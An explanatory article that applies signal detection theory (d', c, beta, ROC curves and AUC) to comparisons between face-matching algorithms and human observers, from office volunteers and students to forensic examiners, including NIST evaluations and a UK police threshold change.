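# Signal detection theory for comparing AI classifiers with human decision makers

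## How signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias

Signal detection theory is a statistical framework for decisions between two alternatives when the evidence is noisy. It uses one set of answers to measure both how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart and which answer the observer leans towards. The observer can be a person, a blood test or a computer program, so researchers use the theory to compare artificial classifiers with people.

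A border officer and a face-matching program might judge the same pairs of photographs, each made up of a passport picture and a picture from the gate. Some pairs show the same person and the rest show two different people. If the program is right on 90% of the pairs and the officer on 80%, the program may be better at comparing faces. But the officer could also compare faces just as well and score 80% because of a strong reluctance to turn travellers away. Poor face comparison calls for training or a better tool, while reluctance calls for different instructions, and a manager cannot tell from percent correct which of the two is the problem.

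Signal detection theory grew out of work on sensation and radar. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random each time it is lifted, so a person comparing two similar weights will sometimes pick the wrong one even without guessing. Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) traces the modern measures to that proposal. Radar engineers in the 1940s similarly struggled to tell echoes from static. The mathematics took shape in the early 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall described ideal signal detectors and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. Two younger colleagues, David Green and John Swets, extended the work in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.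 In 1988 Swets used the same measures in the journal *Science* to compare diagnostic systems as different as weather forecasts, medical images and lie detectors.

### Four outcomes and two distributions

The analyst first chooses one kind of case as the signal. For the photo pairs, the signal here is a pair showing the same person. Biometrics engineers call this a mated pair, and they call a pair showing two people a non-mated pair. "Yes" means "same person", and every answer falls into one of four cells.

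| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Same person (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Different people (non-signal) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of signal cases that get a "yes". The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signal cases that get a "yes"; for face matchers, engineers call it the false match rate. The miss and correct rejection rates add no information because they are simply one minus H and one minus F. Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false alarm rate "specificity". This can be confusing, because in signal detection theory sensitivity means the ability to tell signal cases from non-signal cases, which can't be measured from one row of the table. Wixted gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, is then tested on the same 25, and says "yes" to each one. The person gets a perfect score, but could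 have an excellent memory or be an amnesiac who says "yes" to everything. Only a test that includes new faces can distinguish the two.

The theory adds to the table a model of how each answer comes about. Every photo pair produces some amount of evidence on a single scale. This evidence is a similarity score for the program and a private impression of likeness for the officer. Same-person pairs produce more evidence on average, but ten years of ageing can move a same-person pair down the scale, and a chance resemblance can move a different-person pair up. The evidence therefore forms two overlapping distributions, one for signal cases and one for non-signal cases. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

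The hit rate is the proportion of the signal distribution that lies above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of the non-signal distribution above it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the non-signal mean is 0, the signal mean is 2 and the criterion is 0.5. In this example, 93% of signal cases and 31% of non-signal cases exceed the criterion. Both rates rise when the criterion is lowered and fall when it is raised. Increasing the hit rate while reducing the false alarm rate requires less overlap between the distributions, which takes better evidence or a better observer.

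### The formulas for d', c and beta

Two observed rates are enough to reconstruct the positions of the distributions, which cannot be observed directly. The z-transform makes this possible by converting a proportion into a distance. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the area lies below the mean, so z(.50) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(.16) is about −1.

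Suppose an officer accepts 84% of the same-person pairs and 16% of the different-person pairs. For 84% of the signal distribution to lie above the criterion, the criterion must sit one standard deviation below the signal mean. For 16% of the non-signal distribution to lie above it, it must sit one standard deviation above the non-signal mean. The two means are therefore two standard deviations apart. That distance is the measure of sensitivity, d' (read "d prime"):

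d' = z(H) − z(F)

A d' of zero means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of case apart at all. There is no upper limit.

Response bias is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two means, where the two curves cross. The criterion lies −z(F) above the non-signal mean and the midpoint lies d'/2 above it. Subtracting one from the other gives

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

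A positive c describes an observer who is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative c one who is ready to. An older measure, beta, describes the same cut-off as a likelihood ratio: the height of the signal curve at the criterion divided by the height of the non-signal curve there. It follows from the other two measures:

beta = exp(d' × c)

Beta equals 1 for an observer with no bias and exceeds 1 for one who is reluctant to say yes. In Stanislaw and Todorov's case, the heights are .1295 and .3521, so their ratio, beta, is .37, and c is −0.50. They note that many authors now prefer c, because beta changes with sensitivity even when the criterion stays the same distance from the midpoint. When c is 0.5, for example, beta is 1.65 for an observer with a d' of 1 and 4.48 for one with a d' of 3.

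Papers use different conventions for c, so readers need to check them before comparing values. Some papers leave out the minus sign in the formula, so that negative values mean reluctance to report a signal. Others, including Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, measure c from the non-signal mean, so that an unbiased observer has a c of d'/2. If a study of the same border gate treats impostors as the signal, c also changes sign, but d' stays the same.

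### Three observers with the same accuracy

Let three observers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs, and let each get 160 of the 200 right.

| Observer | H | F | Correct | d' | c | beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| B | .70 | .10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 | 1.98 |
| C | .80 | .20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 1.00 |

For observer A, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.30) is −0.52. Their difference, calculated from the unrounded values, is 1.81, and the negative of half their sum is −0.38.

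A and B are equally good at telling faces apart, but A lets through three times as many impostors as B, and B stops three times as many genuine travellers as A. C has no response bias and is slightly worse at telling faces apart. All three have the same accuracy because C's neutral criterion makes up for its lower sensitivity. On a balanced set of cases, a neutral criterion gives the most correct answers possible for a given d', and A or B would reach about 82% accuracy with one.

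Wixted compares one person with a hit rate of .84 and a false alarm rate of .16 with another whose rates are .98 and .50. Both have a d' of about 2, but their accuracies are 84% and 74%, only because the second person is more willing to say "yes".

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 95% of the pairs at a real gate show the same person, and the three observers keep their hit and false alarm rates, A is right 89% of the time, C 80% and B 71%. The measures d' and c do not change, because H and F each depend on only one kind of case.

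Wixted argues that percent correct also relies on a theory of how observers decide, although some researchers prefer it because they think it makes no assumptions about hidden distributions. Any score that combines a hit rate and a false alarm rate into one number treats some pairs of rates as equal and others as unequal, which implies such a theory whether or not the researcher has one in mind. Signal detection theory also makes assumptions, but they are explicit, so others can test them.

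### The ROC curve

One way to test them is to look at the same observer under several criteria. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. Both rates rise from 0, when the observer never says "yes", to 1, when the observer always does. An observer who cannot tell the cases apart moves along the diagonal between those two points. The better the observer can tell them apart, the more the curve bows towards the upper left.

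For a machine that produces scores, an analyst can compute the curve by setting the threshold at each score. A person's evidence can't be observed directly, but the analyst can approximate the curve from confidence ratings. Suppose an officer sorts 100 same-person and 100 different-person pairs into four confidence categories instead of answering yes or no.

| Rating | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | H at this cut-off | F at this cut-off |
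|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely the same | 70 | 10 | .70 | .10 |
| Probably the same | 20 | 20 | .90 | .30 |
| Probably different | 8 | 30 | .98 | .60 |
| Surely different | 2 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The analyst first counts only "surely the same" as a "yes", which gives the rates of observer B. Counting "probably the same" as well gives the rates of observer A, and counting everything except "surely different" gives a third point. Four categories yield only three useful points because counting all four as "yes" would accept every pair. All three points have a d' of about 1.8, so they reflect the same sensitivity under three different criteria.

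The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the curve into a single measure of sensitivity. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal case produces more evidence than a randomly chosen non-signal case, and so also the proportion correct that the observer would reach if shown one of each and asked to pick out the signal. When both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, AUC and d' carry the same information:

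AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a proportion. A d' of 1.81 corresponds to an AUC of .90, and a d' of 1.68 to one of .88. When there are few points, the area depends on how the curve is drawn. Joining the officer's three points with straight lines gives an area of .87, while a smooth curve through them gives .90. Stanislaw and Todorov warn of this underestimate. It matters when comparing people with machines, because a machine's many distinct scores produce a nearly smooth curve, whose area straight lines barely underestimate.

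Many studies record only a yes or no from their human participants, so each person supplies a single hit rate and false alarm rate, which an analyst can plot as one point on the machine's ROC diagram. If the point lies below the machine's curve, some threshold would give the machine a higher hit rate than the person at the same false alarm rate. If it lies above, no threshold lets the machine match both of the person's rates.

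### When the two distributions differ in spread

The formula for d' assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly suspect. Same-person pairs, for example, might vary more than different-person pairs, because they range from two pictures taken a minute apart to two taken twenty years apart.

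If the signal and non-signal distributions have different spreads, d' depends on response bias. For example, the non-signal distribution might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal distribution a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.25. A strict observer with a false alarm rate of .05 would then have a hit rate of .61 and a d' of 1.93. With a more lenient criterion and a false alarm rate of .30, the same observer would have a hit rate of .88 and a d' of 1.70. The change in criterion alone lowers the apparent sensitivity. A strict machine and a lenient person could therefore differ in d' by this much even if they were equally good at telling signal from non-signal.

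A single pair of rates cannot reveal the problem, because one can always draw two equal-width curves that fit it exactly. An ROC curve can. If the analyst applies the z-transform to both axes, normal distributions turn the curve into a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the non-signal distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. Equal spreads give a slope of 1, as the officer's ratings above do. In the example with unequal spreads the slope is 0.8. The area under the curve then follows from the line itself:

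AUC = Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²))

With an intercept of 1.6 and a slope of 0.8, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is .89, whichever criterion the observer uses. Multiplying the z-transform of AUC by √2 gives d_a, a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads. Here d_a is 1.77, between the two misleading values. Wixted thinks AUC is often the more robust choice for applied comparisons, which don't require a theory of the underlying evidence.

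### Hit rates of 1 and false alarm rates of 0

Another problem arises when an observer makes no errors of one kind. An officer who accepts all 25 same-person pairs has a hit rate of 1. Because z(1) is infinite, d' is infinite or undefined. Such rates are common with strong classifiers and in short human tests.

The usual interpretation of a hit rate of 1 is that the true rate is slightly lower and a longer test would have produced a miss. The log-linear correction applies this idea by adding 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of signal and non-signal trials, before computing the rates. This changes the officer's hit rate from 25/25 to 25.5/26, or .98. Proponents apply the correction to every observer in a data set, including those with no rates of 0 or 1. The main alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N),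 where N is the number of trials used to compute the rate, and leaves other rates unchanged.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d'*, compared the two rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d', criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d' and its errors were always underestimates, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d' of 3, a false alarm rate of .05 and 100 trials, the average estimate was 3.12 under the 1/(2N) rule and 2.98 under the log-linear rule. Errors were far larger for very lenient observers. With a true d' of 1, a false alarm rate of .95 and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56.

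Corrections cannot supply the missing information, so the corrected d' for a flawless run depends on the number of cases. Under the log-linear rule, it is 4.1 for 25 signal and 25 non-signal cases, and 6.6 for 1,000 of each. A program that has judged thousands of pairs can therefore show a higher d' than a person who has judged fifty, even if neither made a mistake. Wixted advises treating frequent extreme rates as a fault in the procedure, a sign that the task is too easy or the test too short, and using corrections only for the few cases that remain.

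### Thresholds that operators set and criteria that researchers infer

A machine's threshold does the same job as a person's criterion, but it is a number that somebody chose. Changing it leaves every score unchanged and moves the machine to another point on the same ROC curve. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammography, where the signal is a cancer. If doctors act on any estimated cancer probability above 5%, the hit rate might be .80 and the false alarm rate .20. If they act above 2%, the rates might be .95 and .50. With the lower threshold, doctors find 15 more of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 30 more of every 100 healthy women. By the formula above, d' is 1.68 at the 5% threshold and 1.64 at the 2% threshold, so sensitivity is almost the same.

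British police raised such a threshold and reversed the change within weeks. Their system searches a database for faces resembling a suspect's picture, rather than making a one-to-one comparison as a border gate does, but it also reports a possible match only above a threshold score. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) identifies the software in the Police National Database as Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. As Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a potential match also fell from 56% to 14%, according to the online magazine DESIblitz, citing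 *The Guardian*. The council withdrew the order the following month, after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". A published error rate for such a system reflects both the algorithm and the threshold used in the test.

A person's criterion cannot be set or read directly. Instructions, incentives and expectations can shift it, but a researcher can only infer it afterwards from hits and false alarms. People who do the same job may have very different criteria without knowing it. In the 1970s the US Air Force sent 149 metal specimens around 17 bases, where 121 technicians searched them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy-current displays. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false alarm rates ranged from 0 to nearly 1, which points to a complete lack of control over their criteria. Sensitivity also varied, with average AUCs at the bases ranging from about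 .55 to .95. Radiologists had encountered the problem earlier. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to colleagues who read the same X-rays differently, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the disagreement went unexplained until researchers traced part of it to response bias. Averaging over a group can hide such differences, since the mean of several very different criteria may be near zero.

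### Where the criterion should be

An observer who knows how common signals are and what each outcome is worth has good reason to be biased toward one response, and the theory gives how large that bias should be. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the rule in 1954, and Landy sets out the steps.

Let p be the base rate, the share of all cases that are signals, and give each outcome a value, V. After seeing evidence x, the observer should say "yes" if that answer has the higher expected value:

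P(signal | x) × V(hit) + P(non-signal | x) × V(false alarm) ≥ P(signal | x) × V(miss) + P(non-signal | x) × V(correct rejection)

Collecting the terms for each kind of case gives a condition on the odds that this case is a signal:

P(signal | x) / P(non-signal | x) ≥ [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the likelihood ratio of the evidence multiplied by p/(1 − p). Moving that factor to the other side leaves a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, which is what beta measures:

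best beta = (1 − p)/p × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

Since beta = exp(d' × c), the best cut-off c is the natural logarithm of the best beta, divided by d'. This cut-off is higher when signals are rare and lower when misses carry a heavy penalty.

Suppose the signal in a screening programme is a cancer, 1% of the people screened have one, and the reader's d' is 1.81. If only the number of correct answers counts, the ratio of values is 1, the best beta is 99, and the best c is 2.54, far above the midpoint. With that criterion, the reader finds 5 of the 100 cancers among 10,000 people, raises about 3 false alarms, and is right 99.02% of the time. Saying "no" to everybody would be right 99% of the time, so when signals are this rare, maximizing accuracy is nearly the same as never reporting a cancer.

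Now suppose the benefit of finding a cancer rather than missing it is 50 times the benefit of clearing a healthy person rather than recalling them. The best beta falls to 99/50, or 1.98, and the best c to 0.38, which are observer B's values. The reader now finds 70 of the 100 cancers and recalls 990 healthy people, so only about one in fifteen of the people recalled has cancer. This yield is low because of the base rate, so it isn't evidence of a poor reader.

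The formula depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, and people may reasonably disagree about whether 50 is the right number. Often no one has chosen a number. Swets and colleagues found that manufacturers set the thresholds of HIV blood tests when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and that the thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Discarding a pint of good blood does far less harm than telling a healthy person that they may be infected. The base rate also ranged from about 30 infections per 100,000 low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If the values stay constant, the best beta falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range. In a workforce with a base rate of 0.3%, a person who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of carrying the virus.

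An operator who knows the base rate can set a machine's threshold to match and leave it there, but people find the adjustment harder. Landy points out that baggage screeners and radiologists face a conflict between payoffs that call for a lenient criterion and base rates that call for a strict one. The evidence suggests that people choose their criterion poorly when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

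## Face-matching algorithms against untrained people and forensic examiners

Between 1999 and 2017, face-matching software improved from the level of the weakest human volunteers to that of professional forensic examiners. Researchers tracked this by giving people and programs the same pairs of photographs and asking whether each pair showed one person or two. In all these tests, the signal is a same-person (mated) pair, so a false alarm means judging two different people to be the same person.

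### Mugshots and office volunteers

The human data for the first comparison come from July 1999, when 21 employees of AiT, a company that later became part of 3M, volunteered to judge pairs of police mugshots on a website from their offices. The mugshots came from a database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also runs large public tests of face recognition software. A third of the pairs showed the same person, in pictures taken six and a half years apart on average and up to 37 years apart. The volunteers had no special training and no time limit, and took about ten seconds per pair. They chose among "same", "probably same", "not sure", "probably different" and "different".

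Adler and Maclean published the first results in 2004, in *Performance comparison of human and automatic face recognition*. They reduced each volunteer's ratings to a yes or no, using whichever cut-off gave that volunteer the fewest total errors. They then plotted each volunteer as a single point beside the error curves of the best commercial programs available to them in 1999, 2001 and 2003. The 2003 program outperformed about 20% of the volunteers. Choosing the cut-offs this way slightly favours people, because someone working at a border gate has to set a cut-off without knowing the right answers.

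Adler and Schuckers (2007), in *Comparing Human and Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, drew a whole curve for each person. They scored the answers from 5 for "same" down to 1 for "different" and treated the numbers like a program's similarity scores. This is the confidence-rating method for an ROC curve, except that biometrics engineers usually plot the false match rate against the false non-match rate rather than the hit rate. The false non-match rate is the share of mated pairs that a matcher rejects, or one minus the hit rate.

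The volunteers used the scale in different ways. Some almost never answered "same", and some chose "not sure" where others chose "probably different". A 4 from one person meant something different from a 4 from another, and neither corresponded to any particular score from a program. Adler and Schuckers avoided this problem by comparing the curves instead of the scores. They drew straight lines outwards from the corner of the diagram where both error rates are 100% and measured the distance along each line to a curve, with a longer distance meaning fewer errors. They called a person better than a program only if the person's curve lay farther out along every line in the middle of the diagram, between a false match rate of 15% and a false non-match rate of 15%. If neither curve lay farther out along all of those lines, they recorded no winner.

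Very few of the volunteers did worse than the best program of 1999. Against the best program of 2006, 29.2% of them did better and 37.5% did worse, with no winner for the remaining third. Those shares match 7 and 9 people out of 24, but the paper reports 21 volunteers, so one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the 2006 program was about as good as a typical volunteer. The volunteers differed widely, and the best had error rates about a tenth of those of the worst.

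The result also applies only to the middle of the curve. At strict thresholds, where a matcher rejects many mated pairs, the programs tended to have lower false match rates than people. Adler and Schuckers suggest that vendors may have tuned their products for searching databases, where false matches are a particular problem.

### Easy and difficult pairs under changing light

Adler and Schuckers paired different people at random, without matching them for sex or ethnicity. They reasoned that people can easily tell a man from a woman, so removing mixed-sex pairs would unfairly help the programs. In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues instead used only pairs of white faces of the same sex, so that observers had to compare the faces rather than rely on sex or ethnicity.

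The photographs came from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US government-funded competition that began in 2004. In its hardest experiment, seven algorithms compared pictures taken under passport-style lighting with pictures taken in settings such as corridors. Each algorithm produced a similarity score for all of the roughly 128 million possible pairs.

People could not judge all 128 million pairs, so O'Toole and colleagues sampled difficult and easy ones. They scored the similarity of every pair with principal components analysis, an older technique that compares the overall patterns of light and dark in two aligned images. A mated pair, which shows the same person twice, counted as difficult if its score was more than two standard deviations below the average for mated pairs. A non-mated pair counted as difficult if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average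 for non-mated pairs. Easy pairs came from the opposite ends of the two distributions.

In the main experiment, 49 students saw 240 pairs of faces, half easy and half difficult, for two seconds each. They rated each pair from 1 ("sure they are the same") to 5 ("sure they are not the same"). To calculate d', the researchers counted ratings of 1 and 2 as "same" and all others, including "don't know", as "different". This rule makes the students look more reluctant to say "same" than they would if "don't know" counted as "same". It doesn't affect the ROC curves, which use every rating and were used for the comparison with the algorithms.

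On the difficult pairs, three of the seven algorithms were more accurate than the students and four were less accurate. On the easy pairs, six were more accurate than the students, and the seventh was more accurate only at low false alarm rates. O'Toole and colleagues thought the easy pairs might be those with little difference in lighting, which a program can match by comparing the images directly. They had no firm explanation for the results on the difficult pairs, but two of the three algorithms that beat the students had learned from several pictures of each person how lighting changes a face's appearance.

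Two seconds seems to have been long enough for a fair test, since 22 other students with unlimited time did no better and accuracy fell only when the researchers cut the exposure to half a second. A more serious limitation is that the students knew none of the faces. People recognise faces they know well despite large changes in lighting and pose, so the result applies to a security guard's task but is weak evidence about everyday recognition. The study also left out the ordinary pairs between the two extremes and tested no one who compares faces for a living.

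### Forensic examiners and four neural networks

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested professionals in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. The 57 forensic facial examiners came from five continents and do slow, rigorous comparisons that can serve as evidence in court. The 30 facial reviewers are trained to do faster comparisons, which police may use to generate leads. The 13 super-recognisers had no training, but each had either qualified through a standard face recognition test or worked professionally as a super-recogniser, for example for the London police. The two control groups were 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but no expertise in faces, and 31 undergraduates, who represented the general public.

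Everyone judged the same 20 pairs, of which 12 showed the same person and 8 showed different people. Answers ranged from +3 ("the observations strongly support that it is the same person") to −3 (strong support that the pictures showed different people), with 0 meaning no support either way. The wording followed scales that examiners use in their work. The students answered in a single session, while the other groups had three months. The examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools.

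The four algorithms were deep convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from very many labelled photographs to convert a face into a list of numbers. The similarity score measures how close two lists are. None had trained on pictures from the set used in the test. Phillips and colleagues named each algorithm after its year and computed an AUC for every person and every algorithm.

| Observer | People tested | AUC (median for groups) |
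|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A2017b | | .96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | .93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | .87 |
| Algorithm A2017a | | .85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | .83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | .76 |
| Algorithm A2016 | | .76 |
| Students | 31 | .68 |
| Algorithm A2015 | | .68 |

In two years the algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. All three groups of face specialists scored higher than the fingerprint examiners and students, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. In a later study, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, the order of examiners and super-recognisers was reversed. Seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult pair-matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. With so few people, the gap between the two specialist groups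 could again be due to chance.

Scores varied widely within the groups. Each of the three specialist groups had at least one member who scored below the median student, while 35% of the examiners, 23% of the super-recognisers and 13% of the reviewers scored higher than A2017b. A court that hears from one examiner therefore can't assume that this person performs at the examiners' median of .93.

An AUC is also easy to misread as a percentage of correct answers. David White, a co-author of the study, wrote in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* that students made over 30% errors on average and the professional groups less than 10%. The figures for students and examiners resemble one minus the AUC, which is the error rate for picking out the mated pair when shown one mated and one non-mated pair. Judging one pair at a time is harder. If the two distributions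 are normal with equal spreads, an AUC of .68 corresponds to a d' of 0.66, and even an observer with a neutral criterion would be wrong 37% of the time. For an AUC of .93, d' is 2.09 and the error rate is 15%.

### Averaging an examiner's ratings with an algorithm's scores

Phillips and colleagues also tested combined judgements by picking people at random from a group, averaging their ratings for each pair of photographs and computing an AUC from the averages. Two reviewers together reached a median AUC of .93, the same as one examiner. Three super-recognisers or four examiners reached 1.0. Ten students reached .88, below a single typical examiner.

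The researchers combined a person with an algorithm by rescaling the algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaging the two for each pair. One examiner averaged with A2017b had a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than two examiners averaged together. Adding A2017a or A2016 helped about as much as adding a second examiner, even though A2016 alone scored far lower than an examiner (.76 against .93). Adding A2015 brought no improvement.

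Signal detection theory explains why averaging helps. Suppose two observers have sensitivities d'₁ and d'₂, and the noise in their evidence is independent. After averaging, the distance between the means of the signal and non-signal distributions is (d'₁ + d'₂)/2, but the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 1/√2, because one observer's noise partly cancels the other's. The sensitivity of the average is therefore

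d' of the average = (d'₁ + d'₂)/√2

By the formula above, a typical examiner has a d' of 2.09, and the algorithm A2017b, with an AUC of .96, has a d' of 2.48. If their errors are independent, averaging their scores should give a d' of 3.23, or an AUC of .99. Averaging the scores of two examiners with independent errors should give an AUC of .98.

The gain is smaller if the observers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, ten students should reach an AUC of about .93. They achieved .88, which suggests that many of them misjudged the same photographs. Phillips and colleagues think an algorithm makes a better partner for an examiner than a second examiner does because people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses. That explanation fits the result for A2016, although the study did not directly examine which pairs the examiners and the algorithm each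 got wrong.

The examiners in this experiment never saw the algorithm's scores. The arithmetic depends on that independence, which may not hold in an office where the reviewer sees the algorithm's answer before deciding.

### How much 20 pairs can establish

Phillips and colleagues used only 20 pairs because that was the number examiners said they were willing to compare in three months. With 12 mated and 8 non-mated pairs, the AUC summarises 96 comparisons between a mated and a non-mated pair. A2017b's AUC of .96 means that it put about 4 of the 96 in the wrong order, while a typical examiner, with an AUC of .93, put about 7 in the wrong order. All of the algorithm's errors could have come from a single non-mated pair that scored higher than four mated pairs. The usual formula gives a standard error of about .04 for the algorithm's AUC, which is larger than its lead over the examiners. The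 evidence therefore supports the claim that the algorithm was in the same range as examiners but is too weak to show that it was better.

The small number of pairs also makes perfect scores less impressive. If an examiner and A2017b made independent errors, averaging their ratings would put about 1 of the 96 comparisons in the wrong order, so a median of 1.0 is close to what the theory predicts for a good but fallible combination. A perfect AUC also doesn't require correct answers. Someone who rated every mated pair +3 and every non-mated pair +2 would have an AUC of 1 despite judging that all 20 pairs showed the same person.

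The researchers' choice of pairs may have favoured the newer algorithms. They started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people at the University of Notre Dame. For one pool, they used the leading algorithms of 2006 to find hard images, then kept the pairs on which good student participants had made the most errors. For another, they drew on pairs for which the 2006 algorithms had scored every same-person pair lower than the different-person pairs. They then sorted both pools by how difficult forensic examiners had found the pairs in an earlier 30-second test. Pairs that are hard for one group of people are likely to be hard for another, but a neural network from 2017 may not share the weaknesses of software from 2006. On randomly chosen pairs, the people might have done better relative to the algorithms, although both would have made fewer errors.

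Facial examiners had three months and laboratory software, while students had one sitting, so the gap between .93 and .68 reflects working conditions as well as skill. Fingerprint examiners also had three months and could use the image software on their computers, but they reached only .76. More time and tools of that kind evidently do not turn an untrained person into a facial examiner. The researchers wanted the examiners to work as they would on a real case, which is the relevant test for a court, but an employer choosing staff to check passports in a few seconds each would need a different test.

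Phillips and colleagues chose the AUC to avoid response bias, so their main results don't show where each observer's criterion lay. Two groups with similar AUCs can behave quite differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale and gave answers that were symmetric around its midpoint, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers that were not symmetric. In the 2018 study, super-recognisers were also more likely than examiners to declare with full confidence that two pictures of one person showed different people. In court, a confident wrong answer can do more harm than a hesitant one, but the AUC is the same for either if the order of the pairs doesn't change.

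### Very low false match rates

The AUC covers every possible threshold, but operators of face matchers use only the strictest ones. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, a thief with a hundred stolen phones could expect to unlock one of them with their own face. Database searches need even lower rates because the matcher compares the suspect's picture with every face in the database. At a rate of 1 in a million, a search of ten million faces still produces ten false matches on average, which someone then has to review.

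The Grand Challenge images show the effect of a low base rate, since only 0.32% of the 128 million pairs were mated. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the typical algorithm of the time accepted 42% of the mated pairs, or about 171,000. It would also have accepted about 128,000 pairs of different people, so more than four in ten of its matches would have been wrong. Lowering the false match rate to 1 in a million would leave only 128 such errors, but the algorithm would also miss more of the mated pairs.

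False match rates below 1 in 1,000 take up a thousandth of the width of the ROC diagram, so an algorithm's performance there has almost no effect on its AUC and can be poor even if its AUC on the same kind of images is high. If the distributions are normal with equal spreads, a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean of the non-mated pairs. At that threshold, A2017b, with a d' of 2.48, would accept only about 1% of mated pairs as difficult as those in the 2018 test, and a typical examiner would accept 0.4%. These figures are only an illustration, because they extend a curve far beyond the data, but they show that an AUC of .96 is far below what an automatic gate requires.

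Nobody can check such a figure for a person. To conclude with 95% confidence that an observer's false match rate is below one in a million, a tester would need the observer to judge about three million non-mated pairs without a single false match. At the AiT volunteers' pace of ten seconds per pair, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A program can be tested this way because it compares every photograph in a collection with every other, so a few thousand photographs yield millions of pairs.

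The seven-point rating scale also limits how strict an examiner's cut-off can be, because no answer can express more confidence than +3. If only +3 counts as a match, one examiner's false match rate over eight non-mated pairs is either zero or at least 1 in 8. Phillips and colleagues pooled all 57 examiners and estimated the rate at 0.9%, with an upper limit of 2.2%. The 0.9% estimate is about 9,000 times the false match rate at which NIST now compares algorithms on border photographs. Human and machine curves can therefore be compared in the middle of the diagram, but not at the thresholds in actual use, where only the machine curve exists.

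### Algorithms in the current NIST evaluation

NIST's one-to-one test, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), evaluates algorithms but not people. It runs continuously, and each developer may submit a new algorithm every four months. For each algorithm, NIST calculates both error rates as the threshold varies, then reports the false non-match rate at a fixed, very low false match rate.

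More than 350 algorithms had entered by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. An algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th on pairs of border-crossing photographs. At a false match rate of one in a million, it rejected 1.08% of the mated pairs. If the distributions were normal with equal spreads, those rates would correspond to a d' of about 7.0 and a c of +1.2, which reflects the strict threshold. The d' is far higher than A2017b's 2.48, but much of the difference is because the 2018 test used pairs of photographs chosen to be hard.

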